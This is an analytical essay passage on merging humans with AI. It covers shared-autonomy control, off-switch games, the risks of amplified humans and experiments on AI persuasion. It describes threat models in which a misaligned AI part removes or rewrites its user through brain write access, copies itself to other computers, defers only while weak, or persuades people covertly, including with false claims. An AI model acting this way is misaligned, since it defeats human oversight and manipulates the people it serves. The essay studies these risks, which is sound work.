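Some engineers try to prevent users from losing authority in this way. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps a at 0.8 so that the person always has some influence. In the example of the arm and the cup, though, that cap still allows the arm to move 6 centimeters the wrong way. *BlenDAgger* (2026) gives the person more control when their command diverges from the machine's, when the machine is uncertain, or when the person pushes hard. Other designs give the person less control. In policy shaping, which *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping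 Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) describes, the robot receives only the machine's action, and the person's command merely informs that action. Users report less comfort with this, although it performs better in some situations.

Dragan and Srinivasa also proved that blending never leaves a user permanently stuck, except when the machine counters whatever the user does. They could set that exception aside because an assistive robot has no reason to counter its user, but an AI part with conflicting goals might have one.

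The formula doesn't require the machine's estimate to be an honest guess at the person's wishes, and somebody has to write the rule that sets a. In a merged pair, that rule would largely determine which part governs. *The Borg are coming*, a short online post about the dangers of brain interfaces, similarly argues that the technician who designs an implant and the surgeon who installs it decide where it reads and writes, and under what circumstances.

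### How much a slow part can control

Musk's concern about bandwidth has a counterpart in control theory. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, published in 2000, treated control partly as a matter of reducing uncertainty about what a system will do. They measured uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. Their bound says:

uncertainty removed using feedback ≤ most that can be removed without looking + information the controller gets about the system

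In the simplest example, a system is in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, and a controller can only leave it alone or flip it. A controller that cannot see the state cannot reduce the uncertainty, because a flipped random bit is still random. A controller that can see the state flips the system only when it is in state 1, so the system always ends up in state 0. The one bit of information it gains lets it remove one bit of uncertainty.

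Suppose that Ruth can express 10 bits a second, and that her planner makes 1,000 independent yes-or-no choices a second, each equally likely to go either way. Those choices contain 1,000 bits of information, so by reacting to them she can settle at most 1% of it, and something other than Ruth would settle the rest. Identifying one choice among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so she could reverse roughly one choice each second.

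The 10 bits come from a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people make meaningful choices at about that rate across very different tasks, including typing. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) uses their result to question how much a brain interface would speed people up. More electrodes can record more neural activity, but the person still has to form an intention and confirm that a decoded signal expresses it. A word can be active in the brain without being the one the person means to say. If Ruth's planner acted on such signals without waiting for her confirmation, it would receive more information from her brain, but it would be deciding what she meant.

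The estimate is contested. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a speech rate of about 39 bits a second across 17 languages, which would raise Ruth's share of the choices to about 4%. Jiang also allows that people may have a faster, unmeasured inner stream of plans and meanings.

Under this bound, a slow person can still govern a fast AI with blunt commands, or with general ones if the AI carries them out faithfully. The bound measures uncertainty, not importance, and part of it covers control that needs no information, such as an off switch. Ruth could end all 1,000 choices with one press while knowing nothing about any of them. She could also give a general instruction such as "shorter waits". If the planner reliably turned that into suitable choices, the choices would no longer be independent, and a few bits would be enough to govern them.

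The same limit would barely restrain an AI that tried to control a person. If Ruth's choices amount to about 10 bits a second, then under this bound an AI part that learned that much about them would have enough information to steer them all, though it would still need some way of acting on her.

### The cortex and the limbic system

Proponents of merging can cite the human brain, in which a more intelligent part already seems to serve a simpler one. In a collection of his remarks on organism.earth, Musk says that the cortex is "mostly in service to the limbic system" and hopes that AI will become a third layer of the mind. People can use the cortex to do calculus, yet much of the time they use it to obtain food, comfort and company. If the comparison is right, the more intelligent part of a mind does not automatically take control.

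niplav's objection, that the limbic system is not smarter than the cortex, works best against Urban's version of the comparison, in which the AI resembled the limbic system. In Musk's version the AI corresponds to the cortex, which really is the smarter part. The objection then has to be that the cortex never had independent goals to give up.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has an account of the brain that supports this, dividing it into two interacting systems. The learning subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, produces useless output early in life and improves with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified instincts and trains the learning subsystem with reward signals. In an example Byrnes admits is oversimplified, a human cortex and a squirrel cortex may learn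 in similar ways, but the human steering subsystem rewards high social status while the squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

Byrnes puts the amygdala and hippocampus, which people usually count as limbic, on the learning side along with the cortex, so on his account the limbic system is not quite the right thing to compare with the cortex. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* calls his account a remarkable synthesis. Its author had proposed in 2016 that built-in objectives might train different parts of the cortex. Byrnes's account remains a theory, and he is unsure about much of what the steering subsystem contains.

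If he is broadly right, critics should not claim that the smarter part must always win. The steering subsystem is much less clever than the cortex and has no concept of debt or exam grades, but it supplies the rewards that ultimately lie behind a person's wish to pay off a debt or get good grades. However, it has trained that cortex from the start, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to shape the arrangement. A planner that a company had already trained with other rewards would start with whatever goals that training had produced, and Ruth would have to retrain it using a reward signal that reliably led to the right ones.

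The gradual extension that Sotala and Yampolskiy imagined might avoid this if it learned from the person's own reward signals, as the cortex does. Byrnes's account makes that design more plausible but also explains why it would be hard to get right. A reward may lead to behavior that doesn't serve its purpose, as when someone satisfies a taste for sugar with diet soda. Byrnes expects the same from an advanced AI whose makers reward it for raising a bank balance. The reward would work well until the AI could borrow the money or hack into the bank's website. He thinks nobody yet knows how to give an AI a drive to do whatever its supervisor wants.

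### Removing or rewriting the person

niplav's point about the override applies to the person's influence as a whole. Almost any goal would give a misaligned planner a reason to stop Ruth from interfering, which makes removing her an instrumental goal. niplav concludes that merging can help with alignment only if the AI is already aligned or is not a maximizer. In the example with different goals, Ruth's veto costs the planner 10 every time she catches the trick.

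The strength of the incentive would depend on the circumstances. The planner could do better by leaving Ruth alone if she rarely used her veto, or if an attempt to remove her might lead someone to shut the planner down. It might also need her alive and need her approval. Even if a system has an incentive, it may never act on it.

An AI with write access to a person's brain could much more easily remove that person's influence. niplav argues that an AI that could change a person's neurons could hijack the person and use them to start more copies of itself on other computers. People sometimes find it reassuring that an AI confined to computers can affect the world only indirectly, and connecting it to a human body would weaken that protection. People have long dealt with others who tried to manipulate them through speech, but niplav doubts that anything has prepared the brain for an adversary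 that acts on it directly. Developers could limit the link to a few bits and a few brain regions, but this would make it less useful, and the AI might still do harm because brain regions are not sealed off from one another.

The off-switch game assumes that the planner can predict Ruth's judgment but cannot alter it, which is false if the planner has write access. When the planner would gain from using the separate list, waiting for her is worth 10e to it. If it can change her so that she always approves, waiting is worth 10. It can then leave the switch alone, ask her permission every time and always get it. Her colleagues, and perhaps Ruth herself, would think she was in charge.

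No present device could do this, and niplav is arguing about future ones. niplav also notes that a read-only link would avoid this kind of takeover, although the AI would learn about human psychology more quickly. But merging needs write access, so developers who left it out to remove the danger would also give up most of the merger.

### What the models leave out

The off-switch models cover a single decision, but over a year Ruth might learn which of the planner's suggestions to distrust, and the planner might learn when she is too tired to check. It could also defer to her while it was weak and stop later. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from what the person does with the switch. They note that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide whether to act.

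These games also have no penalty for asking. But Ruth's attention is limited, and a planner that made 1,000 choices a second could ask her about very few of them. Even if her judgment were better than the planner's on every choice, the delay might do more harm than her corrections would prevent.

The models also hold the person's wishes fixed, while a merger might change them. If Ruth came to care about short lists after a year with the planner, U could mean a plan's value according to her old wishes or her new ones. The off-switch game provides no way to choose between them, and the new wishes would be much easier for the planner to satisfy.

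The models would still be relevant if the AI were counted as part of the person, because they require only two influences that can conflict, not two separate parties.

Finally, the models include only the person and the machine. In practice, a company would run and update the planner, and the hospital's board could overrule Ruth. Outsiders might switch the planner off when she could not or would not. They might also decide whose goals it served, without input from either Ruth or the planner.

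## The argument that amplified humans could be unaligned themselves

Suppose Ruth does govern, and her planner has no aims of its own, never tries to change her, and faithfully carries out whatever she decides. The pair will pursue her goals far more skillfully than she could alone. Whether that is safe depends on her goals and her judgment, and nobody has had to rely on either at that level of power.

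An amplified human is a person whose thinking ability is well above the normal human range because of a device, drug, genetic change or AI link. Such a person could be unaligned because humans do not all want the same things. They could live up to every standard they hold and still do things that most of humanity would reject.

### Starting with a human mind

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed several ways to give a superintelligent system good motives. Most apply to a newly built AI, whose makers might write rules for it, restrict it to a narrow task, or give it a procedure for working out what people would want if they thought long and hard. The remaining method, which Bostrom called augmentation, starts with a mind that already has acceptable motives, most obviously a human or a group of humans, and makes it more intelligent.

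John Danaher summarizes the arguments on both sides in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014). Augmentation looks attractive if the other methods prove too difficult, which may well happen. For example, a robot with a strict rule against letting humans come to harm might put everyone into an artificial coma. Ruth would never consider that, even though she could not write a rule that excluded every such mistake. Augmentation would also be the only method available if enhancing people turned out to be the only way to reach superintelligence.

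Augmentation may magnify whatever flaws the original mind has. Danaher remarks that augmenting a Florence Nightingale might be wonderful, while augmenting a Hitler might be nightmarish. The process could also corrupt someone who started out benevolent. His example is a super-rational person who becomes an anti-natalist, someone who thinks it wrong to bring new people into the world, and decides that human extinction would be the best outcome.

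A human may not be the best mind to start from. In an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 14 motivation selection methods*, one participant argued that an engineered AI with years of testing behind it could be safer to augment than a computer emulation of a brain, because its makers could trace its values and safeguards. But developers who train a system instead of writing its goals cannot automatically trace its values, and without that ability they lose this advantage. Still, people trust human minds because they have long experience of them at ordinary levels of ability, and they have no such experience of amplified ones.

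### Ordinary motives with more power

Ruth could do harm without being evil. Suppose she wants her hospital to have the shortest waits in the country. At present, she and other managers lobby the health ministry for money, and officials divide it among them. An amplified Ruth might win every funding argument and hire the best surgeons away from other hospitals. Her patients would do very well, but patients elsewhere would wait longer. Most people would call her loyalty to her own hospital a virtue, and it is one as long as other managers can push back.

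Some people would have much worse aims. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes the "bad principal problem", in which malicious people have powerful AI systems aligned to them. (A principal is the person on whose behalf someone else acts.) It recommends that governments prevent such people from developing very capable systems. A planner that faithfully served Ruth would serve a gangster just as faithfully, so making the AI part obedient would increase this danger. Merging might also make the problem harder to fix afterwards, because the police could not confiscate part of someone's thinking as easily as they can confiscate a laptop.

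Other values are harmless only because the people who hold them are weak. Someone who is certain that everyone should live by the rules of his religion can do little more than preach and vote. If nobody could resist him, he might end religious freedom. People also have to listen to those they depend on. Ruth consults her surgeons partly because she can't run a hospital without them, and if the planner let her do without them, she might stop finding out when she was wrong.

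Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, conclude from humanity's moral record that aligning AI with human preferences "could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it". They are writing about AI, but an amplified human would act on those preferences directly. But Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, points in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) to a centuries-long trend toward better health, more generous welfare and more liberty, which he thinks growing material abundance may have caused. If so, people given more power over their circumstances have, on the whole, used it to become more decent, though they gained it slowly and many people shared it.

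### Judgment in unfamiliar situations

A person with good values could still apply them badly in situations that no human has faced before. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, raised this problem in two December 2018 posts in LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* collection. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those in their training, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. A passage in the wiki page *Human safety problem* compares a human to "a really badly designed AI" that has passed safety tests only on a very narrow range of inputs.

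Dai described several ways even an AI that was trying to help could set off such failures. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. It might offer them pleasures that some part of their motivation could not resist, as video games and social media already do to a lesser degree. If someone asked it to find out what they most wanted, it might in effect search for the point at which their values break down. It could also come up with moral arguments that were extremely persuasive but wrong. For example, Ruth could sincerely ask her planner for the best case for some policy and get an argument so persuasive that she would miss its flaws.

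He also gave an example of a question that ordinary life does little to prepare us for. A player discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. Is it all right to shut the game down? Does it help to save the creatures first, if the player never intends to run them again? What if an identical copy is running on the same machine? Leaving the game on isn't a safe default either, because it might be using resources that could do more good elsewhere. Most of us can put such questions off or leave them to somebody else, but an amplified human might have to settle many of them, with consequences for everyone.

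One reader thought Dai had the danger backwards. Someone may conclude from a grand theory that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, and then their gut feeling against killing keeps them from acting. Dai replied that gut feelings, too, come from a narrow range of experience, but he later suggested that instinct and reasoning act as safety checks on each other, which is a reason to worry about amplifying only one of them. If the planner made Ruth a much better reasoner but left her feelings unchanged, she would get better at explaining them away.

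Another reader pointed out that explicit reasoning has served people well in environments very different from the ones they evolved in. This is the best evidence that human judgment can work in unfamiliar conditions. But people had generations to adjust to cities and factories and could learn from one another's mistakes, while an amplified human might have only months.

niplav worries that much greater insight could also undermine the concepts in which people frame their values. Someone whose whole morality rests on free will, for instance, might become convinced that there is no such thing. People go through crises of this kind already, and usually without the power to remake the world in the meantime. niplav adds that amplified people might simply become "drunk with power", but still regards superintelligent human brains as the lesser danger.

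### Intelligence without moral concern

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that it could be dangerous to make people more intelligent without making them more moral. They had drugs and genetic changes in mind, not brain links. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their own summary, which comes to this:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
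2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, allows ever smaller groups to harm millions of people.
3. In a population as large as Earth's, some people will want to do so unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Nobody can yet bring about a moral improvement on that scale, and probably nobody will soon.
5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes it worse in that respect, until effective moral enhancement is available.

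Harris called the first claim absurd. He argued that a person who raises the alarm when a school catches fire may save hundreds of lives in minutes, and so may a passenger who overpowers a bomber, as Jasper Schuringa did in 2009 on a flight to Detroit with 290 people aboard. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, answered that rescuers must be present when there is a threat they can stop, whereas almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd. They compared a human life to a house of cards, which stands only while most of the cards are in place and falls when someone removes one.

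I think most readers would agree that they have the stronger argument. This matters for merging because, if causing harm is easier than preventing it, a well-meaning amplified person does not cancel out a malicious one of equal ability.

Harris's other objection is harder to answer. He thought better thinking would itself make people behave better, because prejudices such as racism usually rest on false beliefs that education and reasoning can correct. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), similarly doubt that anyone can separate cognitive from moral enhancement. The link would improve both Ruth's thinking and her morals if it helped her imagine what a year's wait is like for someone in pain, but it would probably do little for her morals if it only let her draw up schedules faster. How far intelligence and good conduct go together in practice is partly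 a question for psychologists.

Persson and Savulescu wanted research on moral enhancement to accompany cognitive enhancement, which they did not want to stop. They accepted that this research might need cleverer scientists. Fenton (2010) had pressed them on this dilemma in *The perils of failing to enhance*, arguing that the science that might ruin humanity is also its hope of moral progress.

A brain link with write access might one day strengthen someone's sympathy or sense of fairness directly. But somebody would have to decide which motives to strengthen, and Harris doubted that an intervention could weaken only the bad ones. He suggested that a person who felt no strong aversion to anyone could not respond properly to someone who tortured the people they loved. Improving Ruth's values by adjusting her brain would raise much the same problem as giving an AI good goals.

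### One abuser among many

If any one amplified person could do irreversible harm alone, a group of them is only as safe as its worst member. Suppose that 1% of people would abuse decisive power, meaning power that no one else could resist. Nobody knows the real figure. For n people chosen at random, the chance that the group includes at least one abuser is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which comes to about 39% for 50 people and 63% for 100. For 1,000 people it is a near certainty.

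Safeguards change the result substantially. In the table, vetting turns away nine out of ten abusers and nobody else, so about 0.1% of the people admitted are abusers. Mutual checks mean that the other amplified people stop nine out of ten abusers who act.

| Safeguard | 50 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 63% |
| Vetting | 5% | 10% |
| Mutual checks | 5% | 10% |
| Vetting and mutual checks | 0.5% | 1% |
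| No vetting, but abuse takes three abusers acting together | 1% | 8% |

A test that good would be hard to devise, because it would have to predict what people will do with power they have never had, and abusers would have a strong reason to cheat. The applicants also might not be typical. If 5% of the people who sought amplification would abuse it, the same test would still leave a 23% chance of an abuser in a group of 50. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen says he thinks reserving amplification for good people is largely infeasible and ethically fraught. He expects amplification to come mainly from reproductive genetics, where companies already screen embryos for disease risks, and he believes the public would rightly demand equal access.

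Mutual checks look more promising, especially if nobody can do decisive harm alone. If abuse required a majority of the group, the chance of it would be negligible, and adding people would make the group safer instead of more dangerous. Urban's hope that many superhuman people would restrain one another depends on a condition like this. The condition is more likely to hold for a seizure of government, which takes a lot of cooperation, than for the release of an engineered virus, which one person may be able to do quickly.

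All these figures also depend on the assumption that people's faults are independent. Fifty employees of one company, with the same implant and the same training, might develop the same faults. Benson-Tilsen mentions a similar possibility, that an early group of amplified people could become a close community whose members check one another's mistakes less, while everyone else trusts them too much. If there were a 1% chance that all 50 were abusers and a 99% chance that none were, the chance of any abuser would be only 1%, but in that case no one inside the group would stop them.

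### Why amplified humans might still be safer than AI

An amplified human has obvious advantages over a superintelligent AI with no human motives at all, which may be the alternative. Most people love somebody, feel guilt when they hurt others and want their neighbors to think well of them. If Byrnes is broadly right about the brain, these feelings depend on built-in drives that would survive any enhancement that left the steering subsystem alone. The online essay *Biological superintelligence* goes too far in claiming that enhanced or brain-like minds would solve the alignment problem by avoiding it entirely, provided they arrived before AGI. A human starting point does not guarantee good conduct at any level of power, though it makes good conduct more likely than a starting point nobody understands.

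Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI risk researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favor enhancing human intelligence over building superintelligent AI, largely because they are pessimistic about AI. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes their concern that training leaves an AI with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high scores, and that these drives lead to catastrophe once the AI is powerful enough or its situation is new enough. The essay treats this concern as serious but less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, particularly for AI systems of intermediate ability. If trained systems turn out to be less alien than the two expect, starting with a human offers less of an advantage.

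According to Benson-Tilsen, Yudkowsky mainly hopes that much smarter people would work out how to align AI during a delay in its development. They would not need decisive power to do this. They could be researchers with colleagues, employers and police around them, as very clever people are now. Benson-Tilsen himself also has fairly modest amplification in mind, perhaps 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. Most of the dangers of an all-powerful Ruth would be much smaller with someone like that.

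Benson-Tilsen's own case begins with a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. He admits that this is not really a proof, and he gives a counterargument in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so the present level may be special, and a rapid change could disrupt whatever ability society has to control dangerous technology. This counterargument is stronger against a sudden merger than against genetic changes that take a generation to show their effects.

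He also starts from nearly the same asymmetry as Persson and Savulescu but reaches the opposite conclusion. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but making the patient better takes a great deal of knowledge. Because good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones, he argues, extra brainpower should help people who are trying to do good more than those who are not. Which conclusion is right depends on what people lack. Amplification is dangerous if plenty of people would like to cause a disaster and lack only the ability, but it could save them if most people want to prevent disasters and nobody has worked out how. Both may be true, in which case much depends on who is amplified.

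Benson-Tilsen expects wide access to amplification to favor the majority, who could use their new abilities to restrain the few who break the rules. But he lists reasons why they might fail. Ordinary people may find it hard to tell when an amplified person is lying or overconfident. The first people to use a risky technology may be unusually reckless, and they may become hostile if others persecute them for using it. Even with good intentions, more intelligent researchers might speed up AI itself more than AI safety, because research on making AI more capable offers more experiments to run and more work that people can do in parallel. He compares the worst case to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. He does not believe all of these arguments as he states them, and he still expects amplification to reduce the risk from AI.

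One of his readers was less sure that a lack of intelligence was the problem. The reader estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and said that almost none of them are doing anything about the dangers of AI. Someone else in the discussion thought the number was too high, but the point holds even if it is lower. niplav counters that wisdom may not be separate from intelligence, and that people may come to take AI risk seriously mostly because they happen to come across the arguments. In that case, more intelligence would help, because amplified people could get through more arguments faster.

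Genetic enhancement would also take time, because children with enhanced genes would have to grow up before they could help. Another reader guessed the whole process would take about 50 years. *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help*, which openly argues only one side, replies that nobody should be very confident that AGI will arrive within a decade or two.

Most of this argument concerns people made smarter by biology, without any AI, so it applies only partly to merging. Although Ruth would bring human feelings to the pair, the planner would still behave as its training had shaped it to. A reader of *Biological superintelligence* was reminded of the film *Spider-Man 2*, in which a scientist attaches AI-controlled mechanical arms to his body and the AI takes control of him. Ruth's decency could make the pair safer than an AI alone only if she, not the planner, actually decided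 what they did.

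## Experiments on people who think and decide with AI

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people who write, diagnose and make choices with AI at a keyboard, though nobody can watch a merged Ruth and her planner disagree. A person working with AI this way is a weak form of the coupled system, with a slow link and a human who nearly always has the final say. If people can't keep their own judgment under these easy conditions, it is hard to see why they would do better with a closer link.

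### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue for one side.

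People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue for it, and a critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. People's own opinions, which the researchers asked for afterwards, also shifted, so they were probably not just accepting suggestions because pressing a key is easier than composing a sentence. Among those with the favorable assistant, 45% said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. The average shifts in opinion were small, at 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations in the two directions, but the task took only about six minutes.

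Only 30% of people noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it argued against their own view, and only 10% noticed when it agreed with them. Most also denied that the assistant had affected their argument.

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. On a five-point scale, those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those without one. Roughly 30% of those with the assistant never accepted a suggestion, but their opinions moved too. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, which had less effect than seeing the same arguments as autocomplete suggestions while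 writing.

The earlier work had not measured people's opinions before they wrote, so in the second experiment Williams-Ceci's team asked 1,097 people for their views weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a biased assistant moved toward its position, and those without one did not move. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced." Several of the researchers had also worked on the 2023 study, so the experiment extends their own result rather than independently replicating it. The team measured only short-term effects.

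To study how the influence works, the same group interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026, *Reactive Writers*). Writers who pause are normally searching for their next idea, but the assistant showed them a finished sentence within a second or two, and they began checking whether they agreed with it. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one of them said. Another had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong."

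The writers felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but a veto protects people only from suggestions they disagree with. The assistant had most of its influence earlier, on which ideas they considered. Bhat and colleagues also reanalyzed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that the topics in the suggestions strongly predicted the topics in the finished posts, even in the parts people wrote themselves. Some of that link may reflect the writers' influence on the assistant, since it was continuing text they had already begun, but the randomized comparisons do not have this problem.

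Ruth would be in much the same position. She can reject any plan the planner sends her, but if the plans arrive before she has thought of her own, she may spend her day judging them and never notice which options are missing.

### When warnings help

Telling participants about the assistant's bias did not change how far their opinions shifted, although Williams-Ceci's team had expected a warning to protect them. The team told some participants before they wrote and others immediately afterwards.

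Warnings have worked better with chatbots. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk about politics with an AI that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a short notice that language models can sound confident while presenting information selectively, and may have been instructed to persuade. Without the notice, opinions moved about 8 points toward the AI's position on a 100-point scale; with it, they moved roughly half as much. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable further benefit. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

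Perhaps the difference arises because a chatbot is visibly separate from the user. People who know that a chatbot is meant to persuade them can discount what it says, while an autocomplete suggestion appears as the rest of their own sentence. This is only a guess, since the experiments also differed in their topics, models and wording. If it is right, merging in Musk's sense would make the AI's influence even harder to discount, because its contributions would feel more like the person's own thoughts than a suggested sentence does.

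A warning can also make people less receptive to good advice. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which researchers told ChatGPT to argue truthfully for positions on which most economists agree. Some of the 2,144 participants first read that its training data leaned toward the party they opposed, and this made ChatGPT less persuasive to them. Ruth needs a way to resist the planner when it is wrong and listen when it is right, which general suspicion does not give her.

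### Knowing when to overrule

Many experiments have measured whether people can tell the two cases apart. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 of them, published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each tested the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

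| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better partner | −0.23 |
| Pair against the better partner, when that was the person | +0.46 |
| Pair against the better partner, when that was the AI | −0.54 |

The AI usually helped the person, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them would have done alone. The loss came from cases where the AI was the stronger partner, which is the situation that merging is supposed to prepare people for.

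In one experiment, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In the same experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, which is worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI and when it has made a mistake.

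A little arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Suppose that the question has two possible answers, that the person keeps any answer on which both agree, and that they disagree in a share d of cases. Let s be how often the AI is right when they disagree, and q how often the person then picks the right side. Then

- AI's accuracy = cases where both are right + d × s
- pair's accuracy = cases where both are right + d × q

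The pair beats the AI only if q is greater than s. If people and the AI made their mistakes about the hotel reviews independently, they would have disagreed on about 48% of them, and the AI would have been right in 69% of those disagreements (s). The pair's score implies that people picked the right side about 60% of the time (q). That is better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin and the 31% from always trusting themselves, but worse than the 69% from always deferring to the AI.

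As the AI improves, a person has to judge disagreements more accurately to improve on its decisions. If Ruth's planner were right in 95% of their disagreements, she would have to pick the right side more than 95% of the time to do better than always following it. The off-switch game produced much the same threshold from the planner's side.

Giving people more information about the AI's answer does not reliably help. In many of the experiments, people saw an explanation of the answer or the AI's level of confidence, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. This weakens the hope that Ruth could oversee a stronger planner if she could see its reasoning, though the explanations in these experiments were fairly crude compared with what a neural link might carry.

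Results were more encouraging in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image. Pairs did slightly better than the better partner working alone (g = 0.19). This gain could be chance, since it comes from only 34 results, but the difference between creating and deciding was statistically significant. Pairs also did better on average in three experiments that gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance, though that evidence is far from conclusive.

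People may also learn when to overrule an AI if they find out how their choices turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn this way. The experiments that did give feedback on outcomes had better results, though this finding is tentative. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, because a person merged with an AI would have years of practice rather than one afternoon. But people learn little from practice when bad outcomes stay hidden. Ruth's waiting list does get shorter when the planner moves patients to a separate list, so the feedback would lead her to think the planner was right.

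The overall pattern has held since chatbots arrived. The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same group, again found that AI helped people (g = 0.53) and that pairs did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). The shortfall was larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. Results on both measures varied very widely between experiments.

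### Doctors with GPT-4

Most of these experiments used simple tasks, often with online workers who had no particular expertise. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether trained professionals get more out of an AI. They gave 50 doctors difficult written cases, and half could use GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, along with the usual reference sources.

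In one trial, doctors who took a test with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference could easily be chance, though the trial was too small to exclude a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors gained little from a tool that was much better than they were at this test.

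The reason is unclear. The researchers suggested that some doctors wrote poor prompts, held on to their first diagnosis, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but did not test these explanations. In a companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided what to do for patients in five cases with no single right answer, and those with GPT-4 did score higher. Both trials used written cases, which leave out examining a patient and deciding which facts matter. Newer models are far stronger than GPT-4, so the gap between doctor and machine on such tests may now be wider.

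If the doctors did ignore good advice, they made the opposite mistake from the writers, who absorbed biased suggestions without noticing. The reason may be that the doctors had already formed an opinion when they turned to the AI, while the writers had not. If so, the judgment that comes first tends to prevail. Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing experiments, told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. That would be hard to do with a planner that could respond to a thought before the person had finished forming it.

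### Persuasion at machine speed

The AI in the medical trials gave answers and let the doctors decide how to use them, but an AI can also try to change someone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several recent models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

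The debaters moved people's opinions on British political questions by 8.3 points out of 100, compared with a chat about something neutral. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. No individual human in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. The practice produced no significant improvement.

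In a further experiment, the AI and professional fundraisers each sought donations for a charity that the fundraisers' firm had represented for years. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did only as well as the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups, the more claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

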